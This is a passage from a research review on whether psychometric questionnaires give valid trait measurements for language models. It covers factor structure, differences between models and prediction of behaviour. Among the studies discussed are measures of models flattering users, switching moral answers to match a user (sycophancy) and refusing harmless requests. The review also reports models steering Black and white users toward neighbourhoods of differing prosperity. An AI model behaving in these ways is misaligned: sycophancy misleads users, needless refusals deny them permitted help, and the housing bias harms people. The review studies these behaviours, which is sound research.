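| GPT-4 | 4.63 (0.34) | 4.05 (0.24) | 1.01 (0.18) | −0.22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.46 (0.14) | 3.75 (0.12) | 1.00 (0) | none |

A researcher with only these figures could report that GPT-4 is unusually honest and that GPT-3.5 Turbo is significantly more sadistic than people, and the second result would suggest a safety problem. The negative correlation between dark traits and honesty in GPT-4's answers would also look like evidence of validity, since the same correlation is found in people.

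The standard deviations suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo denied everything in most runs and endorsed nearly everything in a few, rather than being mildly sadistic throughout. It averaged between 1.68 and 1.70 on all four dark traits, with standard deviations of 1.66 or 1.67. If it answered 6 to every item in about one run in seven and 1 to every item in the rest, the mean and standard deviation would both be about 1.7.

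GPT-4's sadism scores are consistent with one run scoring about 4.5 and the other 386 scoring 1. That single run would need an honesty score of about 3.2 to produce the correlation of −0.22.

Peereboom and colleagues did not factor-analyse the dark-trait answers, because the answers failed a preliminary check, the KMO index, which estimates how much variance the items share. They concluded that no underlying factor exists. But the KMO index is unstable when items nearly duplicate one another, and another of their checks found that some items were almost perfectly predictable from the others. GPT-3.5 Turbo's dark-trait answers probably all moved together. If so, their alpha would be close to 1 because a few runs answered at the opposite end of the scale from the rest.

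Petrov and colleagues also failed to recover the Big Five, using the 44-item BFI. For GPT-4 with demographic personas, estimation failed, probably because the traits were too correlated to tell apart. With self-descriptions, GPT-4's loadings were similar to those of people except on neuroticism, where all but one were below 0.40. For GPT-3.5 with demographic personas, the RMSEA was 0.06, the same as for the human sample, although most loadings were below 0.50. They recognised this as the paradox in which poor items improve the fit. A relative fit index similar to CFI was less affected, at 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.75 for people.

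### From misfit to invalidity

These results show that a language model can answer consistently without its answers having the human factor structure. It is harder to determine whether the questionnaires are invalid for language models. Fit indices alone cannot settle this, because the human samples in all three studies also missed the usual CFI cut-off. A rule that rejects GPT-4 for a CFI of 0.78 would therefore reject people too. Comparing language models with people directly is more informative, and the older models did clearly worse.

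Another difficulty is that the Big Five describe differences between people, and it is unclear what corresponds to a population of people when a language model answers the questionnaire. Suppose a tidy person fills in a questionnaire every day for a year. Their tidiness never varies, so a factor analysis of the 365 questionnaires cannot find a tidiness factor, even though the person is tidy. Repeated samples from one language model may be more like one person's repeated answers than like answers from a population. Peereboom and colleagues reply that, even then, dark traits and honesty should have kept their usual negative correlation. That does not follow, because traits that are correlated across people may not vary together in one respondent's answers.

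Personas avoid this problem, but personas that mostly differ in hobbies, jobs and pets may not vary enough on five separate traits for five factors to emerge. If the respondents are many different language models, as in the study by Plisiecki and colleagues, the factors describe differences between those models.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used a better-matched sample. They gave newer language models information about real survey participants, had each model answer a Big Five inventory as those participants, and compared the results with the participants' own answers. They treated the items as a network and looked for communities of closely connected items. They also estimated loadings, which measure how strongly an item is tied to its community.

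In the first of two datasets, Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five expected communities whatever information the prompts contained. GPT-OSS-120B did so in four of the information conditions, DeepSeek V4 Flash in three and Qwen 3.5 Plus in one. No model's loadings were equal to the human ones. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, which were often stronger. In the second dataset, the human answers did not form five clean communities either. Fewer than half of the items in that dataset had different loadings, so the loadings were partly invariant.

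Some language models therefore now produce the five groups that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not. The remaining differences from the human structure still matter for anyone who uses the scores. If an item about worrying counts for more in a model's neuroticism score than in a person's, a correlation between neuroticism and some outcome in simulated people may not hold in real people.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, reject confirmatory factor analysis of simulated personality as "both trivial and irrelevant". They study role-play and do not claim that a language model has a personality of its own. They point out that questionnaires often fail invariance tests between countries, with CFI values for extraversion and openness generally below 0.90, so no simulation could be expected to pass. They also argue that a test every current system fails cannot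 show which ones are improving. They prefer to compare how average trait scores change with age in simulated and real populations.

The point about invariance between countries is a good reason not to treat the cut-offs as pass marks. The point about progress is weaker, because loadings and fit indices are continuous and can show improvement long before a system meets the cut-offs. Age curves also don't show how answers to different items are related, which is what factor analysis examines. A simulation could match the average conscientiousness of every age group while its answers on tidiness, punctuality and hard work were unrelated to one another. That would be a problem for a researcher studying how traits are connected, though not for one who needs only group averages.

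A poor fit to the human factor structure also doesn't prove that a language model lacks personality. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) oppose giving human tests to AI systems, but they write in *Position* that if measurement invariance fails, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in language models, if it exists there at all. When the structure doesn't fit, though, researchers can't rely on evidence that a questionnaire works for people to show that it works for models.

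### Values from free text

Lin suggests that some of the misfit may come from the rating scale rather than the language models, and cites a study of values as support. In Schwartz's theory, the ten basic values form a circle. Neighbours such as self-direction and stimulation are compatible, so people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly. Values on opposite sides, such as power and benevolence, conflict with each other.

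Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, looked for this circle in 17 language models without asking for ratings. Their method has three steps:

1. Each language model writes free-form answers to questions meant to bring out its values, and GPT-3.5 Turbo breaks the answers into short statements, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities".
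2. A version of Llama 3 8B, trained for the purpose, judges whether each statement is relevant to a value. If it is, the score is the probability that the statement supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it.
3. The scores are averaged for each value and each language model.

Ye and colleagues then correlated Schwartz's ten values across the 17 language models. Scores from free text largely followed Schwartz's circle, with positive correlations between neighbouring values and negative ones between opposites. Scores from questionnaires gave almost all positive correlations, as would happen if some models simply chose higher numbers than others. Subtracting each model's average did not make these scores fit the circle. The researchers also checked four pairs of related values from different theories, such as individualism and self-direction. The average correlation within these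 pairs was 0.57 for free text and 0.21 for questionnaires.

This suggests that a human-like structure can appear when the rating scale is removed. But with 17 respondents, each correlation is very imprecise. For example, a sample correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.8.

The structure could also come from the scoring program. Ye and colleagues say that the program learned how values are related and that this may explain part of the result. If it learned that a statement in favour of helping others also counts against power, every such statement will raise the benevolence score and lower the power score, and the two will correlate negatively across almost any set of texts. A researcher could test for this by shuffling the statements among the 17 language models, which would remove real differences between them. Any circular structure that remained would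 come from the scoring.

The study's method also largely recovered the circle from 791 human-written blogs. But its scores for the four broad groups of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with those from an established method that counts value-related words. The established method may be the poor one, since it misses anything a writer implies without using a listed word. Even so, a measure can reproduce the expected structure while barely agreeing with another measure of the same values.

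### When the human structure does appear

Finding the human factor structure in a language model's questionnaire answers is not enough to show that the model has traits that work as they do in people. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) describes earlier work in which simulated answers to a ten-item Big Five form had a clear factor structure. It also describes a comparison with 1,559 people in which Llama 3 had factor loadings closer to the human ones than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did. A model could produce such results because it has learned which statements tend to go together in people's answers.

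Much of how people's answers to different items correlate can be predicted from the items' wording alone. *semanticfa* (2026) presents software that factor-analyses a questionnaire without any respondents. It converts each item into an embedding, measures the similarity of each pair, and analyses the similarities as if they were correlations. The paper cites a preregistered study by Hommel and Arslan, who trained a language model to predict human correlations from wording and tested it on new items. After adjustment for sampling error, its predictions correlated at 0.59 with the real correlations between items and at 0.84 with those between whole scales.

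Such programs use more than the meaning of words. Hommel and Arslan's learned from human data, and Pellert describes another that learned from the observed correlations between 200,000 pairs of items. A large language model has probably absorbed similar information from published psychology. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) proposes using structure predicted from wording as a starting assumption when a study has few participants, but warns against counting it as evidence from respondents. The same distinction applies to a language model's answers, though they look much more like respondent data than a table of similarities does.

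The prompts can also add structure. In the comparison that favoured Llama 3, some prompts described the simulated person with five adjectives for a single trait. If one group of prompts varies only in words for extraversion and another only in words for conscientiousness, scores on the items for each trait will rise and fall together, separately from the rest. The factors then reflect how the researcher arranged the adjectives and how well the language model matches them to items. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) likewise found that agreement with the human structure of values depended on the prompt, and that it was close under a strategy they call value anchoring.

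In Zhang and Ma's study, Gemma 4 still produced the five communities found in human answers when its prompts contained only a participant's demographic details. But these prompts predicted participants' answers to individual items less accurately than prompts with psychologically relevant information. The five communities therefore could not have come from knowledge of the participants' personalities and more likely came from what Gemma 4 had learned about which answers tend to go together.

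Learned structure is enough for some purposes. A psychologist drafting a questionnaire may use it as an early warning that two items will not correlate, whether or not the language model has the trait. But a claim about the model's own traits needs a test that would give different results for learned associations and a real disposition. Lin notes that structure found on familiar inventories can disappear when the phrasing is unfamiliar, so newly written items are a harder test than the BFI. However, a language model that understands the new items can still apply the same associations.

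## What questionnaire scores distinguish between models

A company choosing between two models needs to know how they differ, which it can't learn from how well their answers reproduce the human factor structure. Trait scores mainly describe differences. Psychologists call someone extraverted if that person is more outgoing than most people, so a score of 3.8 means little without other scores to compare it with. If every model scored 3.8 for extraversion, the score might be accurate but wouldn't help the company choose.

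### Models and personas as respondents

Researchers can test whether a questionnaire separates models by treating each model as one respondent. If they instead give one model many personas, they test whether the questionnaire separates the personas. Suppose two models both score 4.5 for extraversion when playing a sociable person and 1.5 when playing a shy one. The scale clearly separates the personas but not the models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86 for the BFI traits under personas, about the same as for people, but it could have obtained those values even if all its models had been identical.

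In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) list six defining characteristics of a personality trait, one of which is that it differs between individuals. They conclude from earlier research that language models fully meet none of the six. A few of the studies they review found distinct profiles for different models, but most found the same flattering profile, with high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism. Mainz University's press release *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026) reports a similar result from a more recent comparison, in which seven models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did.

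### An adapted inventory and 244 models

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) measured the differences between models directly. They first checked five Big Five inventories for content validity, or how well the items cover what the test is meant to measure in its intended respondents. Researchers usually assess this by asking raters whether each item is relevant and averaging the share of favourable judgements, with 0.80 as a common minimum.

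The original human items failed this check. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only 0.29 for a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO. The Machine Personality Inventory, which draws on the same public item pool despite its name, also scored 0.29. This is unsurprising, since human inventories contain items such as "I leave my belongings around", which make little sense for a language model. Two inventories passed, both of which researchers had adapted more thoroughly for language models.

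Zierahn and colleagues gave the best of the five to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models made up only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores. How well the inventory can rank models depends on what makes up the other 97 per cent. If it were all random variation between runs, scores from two runs would correlate across models at 0.03. If instead 90 of the 97 points came from differences between the traits, because nearly every model scores high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, only 7 points would be noise. The correlation between runs would then be 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.30, which is still too low for comparing models on a single run.

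Scores on four of the five traits also correlated with one another at 0.92 or more, so any two of the four shared at least about 85 per cent of their variance. Ranking models on each of these traits therefore gives nearly the same ranking four times. A preference for desirable answers could cause this, and so could a tendency to agree if few items are reverse-keyed. Neuroticism scores would help to distinguish the two explanations, since only a tendency to agree would raise them along with the other traits. A tendency to agree is plausible because Meyer and colleagues attributed 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models on the IPIP-NEO to response bias.

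Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that training had shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. This could help explain why the differences between models are small. If companies all train their models towards the same ideal of a helpful assistant, the models' average scores will move towards that ideal and may become more alike.

The 244 models could differ little in their scores because they are all about equally conscientious, rather than because they lack the trait. To show this, researchers would need evidence from outside the group, such as untuned models or behaviour in tasks.

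### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues looked for the main differences between models without assuming that these would match human traits. Their study, first posted in May 2026 and revised in October, used the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, anxiety, inner speech and political attitudes. The main analysis used the prompt that left the respondent's identity open and had three steps:

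1. For each questionnaire, the researchers extracted one main dimension from the answers, which gave every item a weight. They used factor analysis if there were more models than items and principal component analysis if there were not. Only models that had answered every item counted at this step.
2. They standardized the answers to each item and added them up using the weights, so that each model had one score per questionnaire. A missing answer counted as average.
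3. They standardized the 45 scores and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models.

The first component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance in the 45 scores, and the second explained 12.0 per cent. If the questionnaires had been unrelated, the first component would have explained about 8 per cent by chance with this many models and scores. It would explain 47.1 per cent if every pair of questionnaires correlated at 0.46, ignoring sign. The models' rankings on questionnaires about very different subjects are therefore related.

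The 45 scores differ from the usual trait scores. Psychologists score the BFI-2 as five traits, but it contributed only one score to this analysis, from a dimension that covers 30.4 per cent of the variance in its items. The analysis therefore discarded much of the variation in the models' answers before the last step. The questionnaires' second dimensions might have been less closely related to one another.

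### What the component reflects

The researchers originally named the component the Pinocchio Axis and interpreted it as the degree to which a model presents itself as having experiences. In the revised version of the study, they make the more modest claim that it reflects partly a model's willingness to say it has inner experience and partly its tendency to give socially desirable answers.

When the prompt told the models to answer as a prototypical human, the variance of a typical item fell by 61 per cent. The models seemed to agree fairly well on how people would answer, but less on how to answer when they were given no persona. A new score for each model, calculated from its original answers with more weight on the items whose variance fell most, correlated with the component at 0.86.

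That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores come from the same answers and the weights in the new score are all positive. A model that answers most items with high numbers therefore gets a high score, whatever the items are about. The 20 items with the largest relative change in variance include both "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" and "Feels little sympathy for others", and agreeing with either one raises the score.

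The human ratings are better evidence because they don't depend on the models' answers. Three psychology students rated 300 items on six properties, including how much each item concerned inner life and how favourably agreement would portray the respondent. The researchers could match 289 of these items. With the other properties held constant, items with more inner-life content correlated more positively with the component, and items that were more flattering to agree with correlated more negatively. Models that scored high on the component therefore tended to agree with statements such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming", which had a correlation of 0.82 with it.

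All six properties together explained 22.1 per cent of the variance in these item correlations. This figure describes differences between items, not between models. Some of the unexplained variance is probably noise, since models gave the same answer only 70.5 per cent of the time when the same item appeared twice with an identical prompt.

The raters also agreed poorly on how far an item depends on a human body, biography or social life. This is a serious gap. Models might reject a statement about a racing heart simply because they have no heart, and the study can't fully separate that explanation from an unwillingness to claim experience.

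The direction of the answer scales may also matter. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire that measures sensitivity to reward and punishment. One of them is "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit", which is odd because it falls at the opposite end of the component from emotional overwhelm. The published BIS/BAS form numbers its answers from 1 for "very true" to 4 for "very false". If the researchers kept that order, a negative correlation means that models at the high end of the component agreed with these items too. The ratings would then have predicted the correlations better if all the scales had run the same way. But the component would also look more like a general tendency to agree, because models at its high end would be agreeing with nearly everything.

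Missing answers are a problem for some of the most relevant questionnaires. Only nine models answered every item of the anxiety inventory, 13 completed the one on inner speech, and 15 completed the one on mental imagery. The item weights for these questionnaires therefore came from the models most willing to answer such questions. Only two models completed the COPE, a questionnaire on coping with stress. With two respondents, one dimension always explains all the variance. The other 48 models received an average score. Only six of the 45 questionnaires had complete answers from fewer than 20 models, so the missing answers probably affect the meaning of the component more than the figure of 47.1 per cent.

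By contrast, the battery also included eight nonsense items about being "gavagai", and 45 models answered all of them. Only two questionnaires were answered in full by more models. A model's willingness to complete a questionnaire therefore appears to be poor evidence that the questions make sense for it.

### Comparing the two studies

The figures of 3 per cent and 47.1 per cent seem to conflict, but they are shares of different totals.

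| | Zierahn and colleagues | Plisiecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 244 models from 49 families | 50 models |
| Questionnaires | One Big Five inventory adapted for language models | 45 questionnaires written for people |
| Scores | Big Five trait scores | One statistically derived score per questionnaire |
| Main percentage | Differences between models are 3% of all score variance | One component is 47.1% of the variance between models in standardized scores |

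Standardizing scores hides how large the differences between models are. Scores of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 become −1, 0 and 1, and so do scores of 2, 3 and 4. One component could therefore account for nearly half of the differences between models even if they were all tiny. The study of 244 models shows how large the differences are on one inventory, while the study of 45 questionnaires shows how differences are related across many.

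The 3 per cent figure may not apply to other questionnaires. Models might differ little on agreeableness but a lot on whether they report an inner voice, since companies probably agree more about the first. In the 45-questionnaire study, models' answers to a typical item had a standard deviation of nearly one scale point (a variance of 0.87). Some of that variation was random, because each model usually answered an item only once.

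In both studies, scales with different names largely measured the same differences between models. The differences measured in one study may not be the ones measured in the other. Giving both sets of questionnaires to one group of models would show whether the merged Big Five traits correlate with the component.

### Two scales derived from models' answers

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data from the 50 models and split the component into two dimensions. The first, A, covers distress, loss of control and socially risky ambitions, such as wanting power. The second, B, covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. They then built a questionnaire around these dimensions, with 24 items for each.

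To check whether the scores depended on particular sentences, the researchers wrote three versions of the questionnaire with no wording in common and gave them to 41 of the original models. Scores for the same dimension correlated at 0.84 on average between versions, compared with 0.27 for different dimensions. A general habit of agreeing would have raised both figures, so it can't account for all of the 0.84. Scores from the original items also correlated at 0.93 with those from eight months earlier.

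Alpha ranged from 0.82 to 0.94, but only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, so response bias could have raised it. The researchers report that raw scores correlated at about 0.6 with yes-saying. In a second sample of 206 open models, of which they could score 183, the correlation between A and B fell from 0.36 to 0.03 when they controlled for an index of agreement. The index has only four items, so controlling for it probably did not remove all of the bias.

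For 67 models in the second sample, the researchers tested both the base model and a version with further training. Scores on B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on A rose by only 0.04 on average, with large changes in both directions among individual pairs. The rise in B resembles the shift towards desirable traits that Zierahn and colleagues found, and both results suggest that training largely determines how favourably a model describes itself.

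The models also answered in different formats before and after training. Base models can't follow chat instructions reliably, so the software restricted their answers to the numbers on the scale, while the trained models answered as chatbots. This difference doesn't affect a comparison within the trained group, where larger models scored lower on A (a correlation of −0.42). Size made little difference among base models (0.11). The researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting the data and say it needs confirmation.

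A model can score low on A and still be able to describe distress. In the first sample, the quarter of models with the lowest scores rated distress items at 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore recommend the inventory for checking how models present themselves, not for judging whether they have experiences.

### Adapting human tests or building new ones

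Researchers disagree about why questionnaires designed for humans distinguish so poorly between models. The questionnaires may be unsuited to models, models may lack stable dispositions, or both may be true.

In a 2025 position paper, Sühr and colleagues argue that the problem lies in how researchers use the test. They compare giving a personality test to a language model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. A test's items and scoring depend on the population in which psychologists developed it, which for the BFI-2 was English-speaking adults. The trait itself may also make sense only for people.

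The paper also objects that models can too easily score close to human averages. In one reference sample, people's average scores on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model can look roughly human on a balanced scale by repeating one answer. A good test for a human trait should be one that a model without the trait would probably fail.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to define new constructs based on how models actually differ. They acknowledge that it is unsettled what counts as a respondent, and that a representative sample is hard to define when thousands of models derive from a few pre-trained ones and new models appear constantly. But researchers studying models have an advantage over psychologists, because they can change a model's training or prompt and observe the effect on its answers.

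Adapting human tests also has advantages. They come with established theories and a vocabulary that users understand, and rewriting the items can make them suitable for models. In their earlier paper, Zierahn and colleagues accept that such tests might help describe how models interact with people, if someone validates them for that purpose. Dregger and colleagues add that new dimensions can turn out to be old ones with new names. For example, an earlier model of chatbot personality has separate dimensions called "approachable", "social-inclined" and "social-assisting" that all resemble agreeableness. Dregger and colleagues raise a similar concern about the 100-item questionnaire that Contreras built for language models.

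The study of 244 models is the best evidence on this question so far. Its adapted items were suitable for language models, but the five traits still did not separate. Unsuitable wording therefore can't be the whole problem, which counts against simply rewording human tests.

Models do have stable differences in how they answer. The two-scale inventory gave similar results after eight months, and Kriegmair and Wulff found consistent differences in how models rate words. After removing each model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, they predicted its remaining peculiarities on one rating scale from those on 13 others. A model's own peculiarities explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as other models' did. Human trait scales capture these differences poorly, and the differences do not necessarily reflect dispositions to act.

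In their October 2026 study, Dregger and colleagues instead asked users to describe the chatbot. Their Artificial Personality Questionnaire began with seven dimensions. Extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness come from the Big Five, humour and honesty from an extension of it, and artificiality and serviceability from research on machines. The researchers tested the questionnaire in three experiments with 395 people in total. One used a clickable mock-up with fixed dialogues, and the other two used live chatbots whose personality the researchers had set through prompts.

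Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over to chatbots, but extraversion did not form a separate dimension. In the third experiment, the researchers also tried the BFI-2, which had poor reliability and a factor structure they could not interpret. Changing the chatbot's personality affected users' satisfaction and whether they intended to keep using it. Knowing about these effects may be more useful to a company designing a customer-service chatbot than the chatbot's description of itself.

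The questionnaire measures perceived personality, which avoids the problems of self-report but limits what the scores can show. The participants rated versions of only three chatbots, so differences between the participants probably caused much of the variation in the ratings. The dimensions may therefore describe how people form impressions of chatbots more than how chatbots differ. To compare models, researchers would need to have many people rate many models on the same tasks, and then separate differences between the models from differences between the raters.

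## Whether scores predict what models do

Users who rate a chatbot as agreeable have at least seen it behave, but a model's rating of itself needs separate evidence before anyone can use it to predict what the model will do. Psychologists have such evidence for people. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites long-term research linking Big Five scores to divorce, career success and mortality. For language models, most results so far are negative, though researchers disagree about why.

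### Agreement between tests

Criterion validity is how well a score predicts something outside the test, such as whether a model that calls itself cautious takes fewer risks in a game. Serapio-García and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.90 between two Big Five inventories, but these are evidence only of convergent validity, the agreement between measures of the same construct.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Two scores can correlate because they share a trait or because they share a method. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares the correlations.

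Suppose 10 per cent of the variance in each score comes from the trait, 70 per cent from the method and 20 per cent from noise. For questionnaires, the method's share could be a habit of agreeing. If caution and warmth are unrelated traits, the correlations are:

| | Caution, questionnaire A | Caution, questionnaire B | Warmth, questionnaire A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, questionnaire B | 0.80 | | |
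| Warmth, questionnaire A | 0.70 | 0.70 | |
| Caution, behaviour in tasks | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

By Campbell and Fiske's standard, measures of one trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by one method. These scores fail this test by a wide margin. The caution questionnaires correlate with behaviour at only 0.10, whereas caution and warmth scores correlate at 0.70 purely because the respondent answered both on the same kind of scale. The two caution questionnaires correlate at 0.80, but they also share a method, so their agreement is not strong support for either.

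Questionnaires described as behavioural measures can still be self-reports. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) compares models' PVQ answers with a set of "behavior questionnaires". The set includes the BFI-2 and a form about how often the respondent does everyday things that express a value, and in both the model is describing itself. Another measure in the set, a game in which the player weighs their own gain against a contribution to charity, is closer to a measure of behaviour.

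### Big Five scores and experimental tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation. The models also did text versions of tasks from psychology experiments:

- In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some won points and others lost them. This measured risk-taking.
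- In a word-association task, it paired words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different social groups. This measured bias.
- It answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. Comparing the first rating with its accuracy, and then with the second rating, gave two measures of honesty.
- It answered moral dilemmas, then saw each one again with a user's opposing opinion. Switching sides counted as sycophancy.

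About 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the direction that research on people would predict, about what chance would produce. GPT-4o matched the human direction in 68 per cent of all its links and Qwen3 235B in 82 per cent. Only the Qwen result was clearly above chance, and with 12 models tested, one such result is not surprising.

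The direction of the link between scores and behavior varied between tasks and model families, so there was no general rule for predicting behavior from scores. A consistent link could have been useful even in the unexpected direction. For example, if models with higher agreeableness scores were always less sycophantic, a company could treat a high score as a sign of less sycophancy.

The results for individual models are weaker evidence against the questionnaire's validity than they seem. Each model's 27 runs differed only in system prompt, temperature and random sampling, and the statistical analysis adjusted for the first two. If a model has a fixed level of agreeableness, most of the remaining variation in its scores is chance, which cannot predict chance variation in a separate card game. The correlation would therefore be close to zero even if the questionnaire were perfectly valid.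 The analyses that combined several models are more informative, and they also found only scattered links between scores and behavior.

The persona experiment avoids this problem because it deliberately creates large differences. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, then tested how well questionnaire scores and sycophancy predicted whether a model had received that instruction. With one way of writing the persona, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received the persona by about 52, holding the other traits constant. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03. A persona for self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire scores but had no reliable effect on risk-taking. Agreeing with a stranger about a moral dilemma is only one way to be agreeable, so the persona may have changed behaviour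 that the task did not measure, such as tone.

### Sexism, racism and moral advice

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) chose tasks closer to ordinary use. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, treating each model as one respondent, and reported moderate reliability. Most models were about as consistent as 144 people when the items were reworded, and most kept at least three quarters of their answers when a colon was replaced with a question mark. Reversing the answer options changed more answers, with Qwen 2.5 7B keeping only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

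Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Across models, sexism and racism scores had a rank correlation of 0.47. Respect for authority correlated at 0.43 with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need protection. Concern for fairness correlated at −0.37 with hostile sexism. These figures are imprecise because there were so few models, but all three have the expected sign.

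The researchers then compared the scores with what 16 of the models did in three tasks:

| Questionnaire | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | Difference in the use of stereotypical words |
| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users | Difference in the neighbourhoods' prosperity |
| Moral values | Advise on everyday dilemmas | Share of advice that upholds each value |

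Questionnaire scores for sexism and racism had weak to strong negative correlations with behaviour, so models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters of any model. For moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

The measure of sexism in the letters has a flaw, however. It counts words in five categories, including "communal" words such as "warm" and "caring", which people use more often about women. The communal list also contains "him" and "her" but not "his". English uses "her" where it would use either "him" or "his" for a man, so letters about a woman contain more "communal" words because of grammar alone. A model that repeated the candidate's name instead of using pronouns would look less sexist. The final score averages the odds ratios for the five categories, so a ratio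 of 4 for communal words and 1 for each of the others would give 1.6, which is within the models' range of 1.42 to 1.75. The scores were fairly repeatable across random seeds (the published figures imply a reliability of about 0.8), but that does not show that they measure sexism.

The housing task does not have this flaw. The smallest Gemma model recommended about equally prosperous neighbourhoods to white and Black users, with a gap of 0.01 on an index built from income, rent, unemployment and similar figures. For Qwen 2.5 72B the gap was 3.21. Jung and colleagues noticed that, within a model family, larger models tended to discriminate more in this task while scoring lower on the racism questionnaire. Both trends could arise because larger models contain more information. A model needs information about which neighbourhoods are prosperous to steer people towards or away from them, and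 a model with more information is also more likely to identify the acceptable answer to a question about race. A company that relied on the questionnaire would still choose a model that discriminates more, even if this explanation is right and low scores neither cause nor reveal discrimination.

### Advice in scenarios built from the same statements

A reference letter is some distance from a statement such as "Women are too easily offended". Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, reduced that distance by deriving the behaviour from the questionnaire itself. They started with 260 statements on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and proceeded in four steps:

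1. They rewrote each statement as a tendency in giving advice. "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that an upset person should do so. They dropped statements that could not be rewritten, such as those about sweating when anxious, which left 155.
2. A language model turned every statement into 16 requests for advice. Each request offered one option that fitted the statement and one that opposed it. Three people checked each request, and 2,262 passed.
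3. Ten other people chose the option they preferred in each scenario.
4. The researchers asked 25 models to rate their agreement with the statements and, separately, to advise the user in each scenario, 20 times over. Another model identified which option each reply recommended, and its decisions matched the researchers' own in all 100 cases they checked.

In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking. The researchers compared self-reports only with responses to scenarios that divided people, because a model that generally favours caution may still recommend speed when speed is obviously right.

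All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a rating below the midpoint doesn't imply a rate below 50 per cent. The rate depends on how attractive the scenarios make the impulsive option. A person who believes in thinking before acting could still choose it most of the time if the options were closely matched.

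The rankings do not have this problem. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait than other models often recommended no more of the matching actions. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably go with more advice in line with it, and for some traits stronger agreement went with less of the matching advice.

Taubenfeld and colleagues had to instruct the models to recommend exactly one option in no more than two sentences, because most models otherwise said both were possible. The study therefore measures what models advise when a user insists on a choice. Self-reports might better predict longer replies that weigh both sides, though nothing in the results suggests this.

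### A questionnaire about the habits of models

Big Five scores might fail to predict behaviour even if models describe themselves accurately, because models may differ in ways that words such as "extraverted" were never meant to capture. Contreras designed the questionnaire described earlier to test this possibility. The 300 original items cover 12 tendencies on which researchers already knew that models differ, including flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. A model responding to "I tend to add disclaimers" does not need to work out how a human trait applies to it.

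The 100 items that remained after factor analysis form five scales:

- Responsiveness covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference covers staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- Guardedness covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests.
- Boldness covers original and opinionated answers.
- Verbosity covers disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

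To measure behaviour, Contreras sent 20 ordinary user prompts to each of 25 models five times, producing 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them on the five qualities. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated all the replies except those from their own companies' models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
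|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

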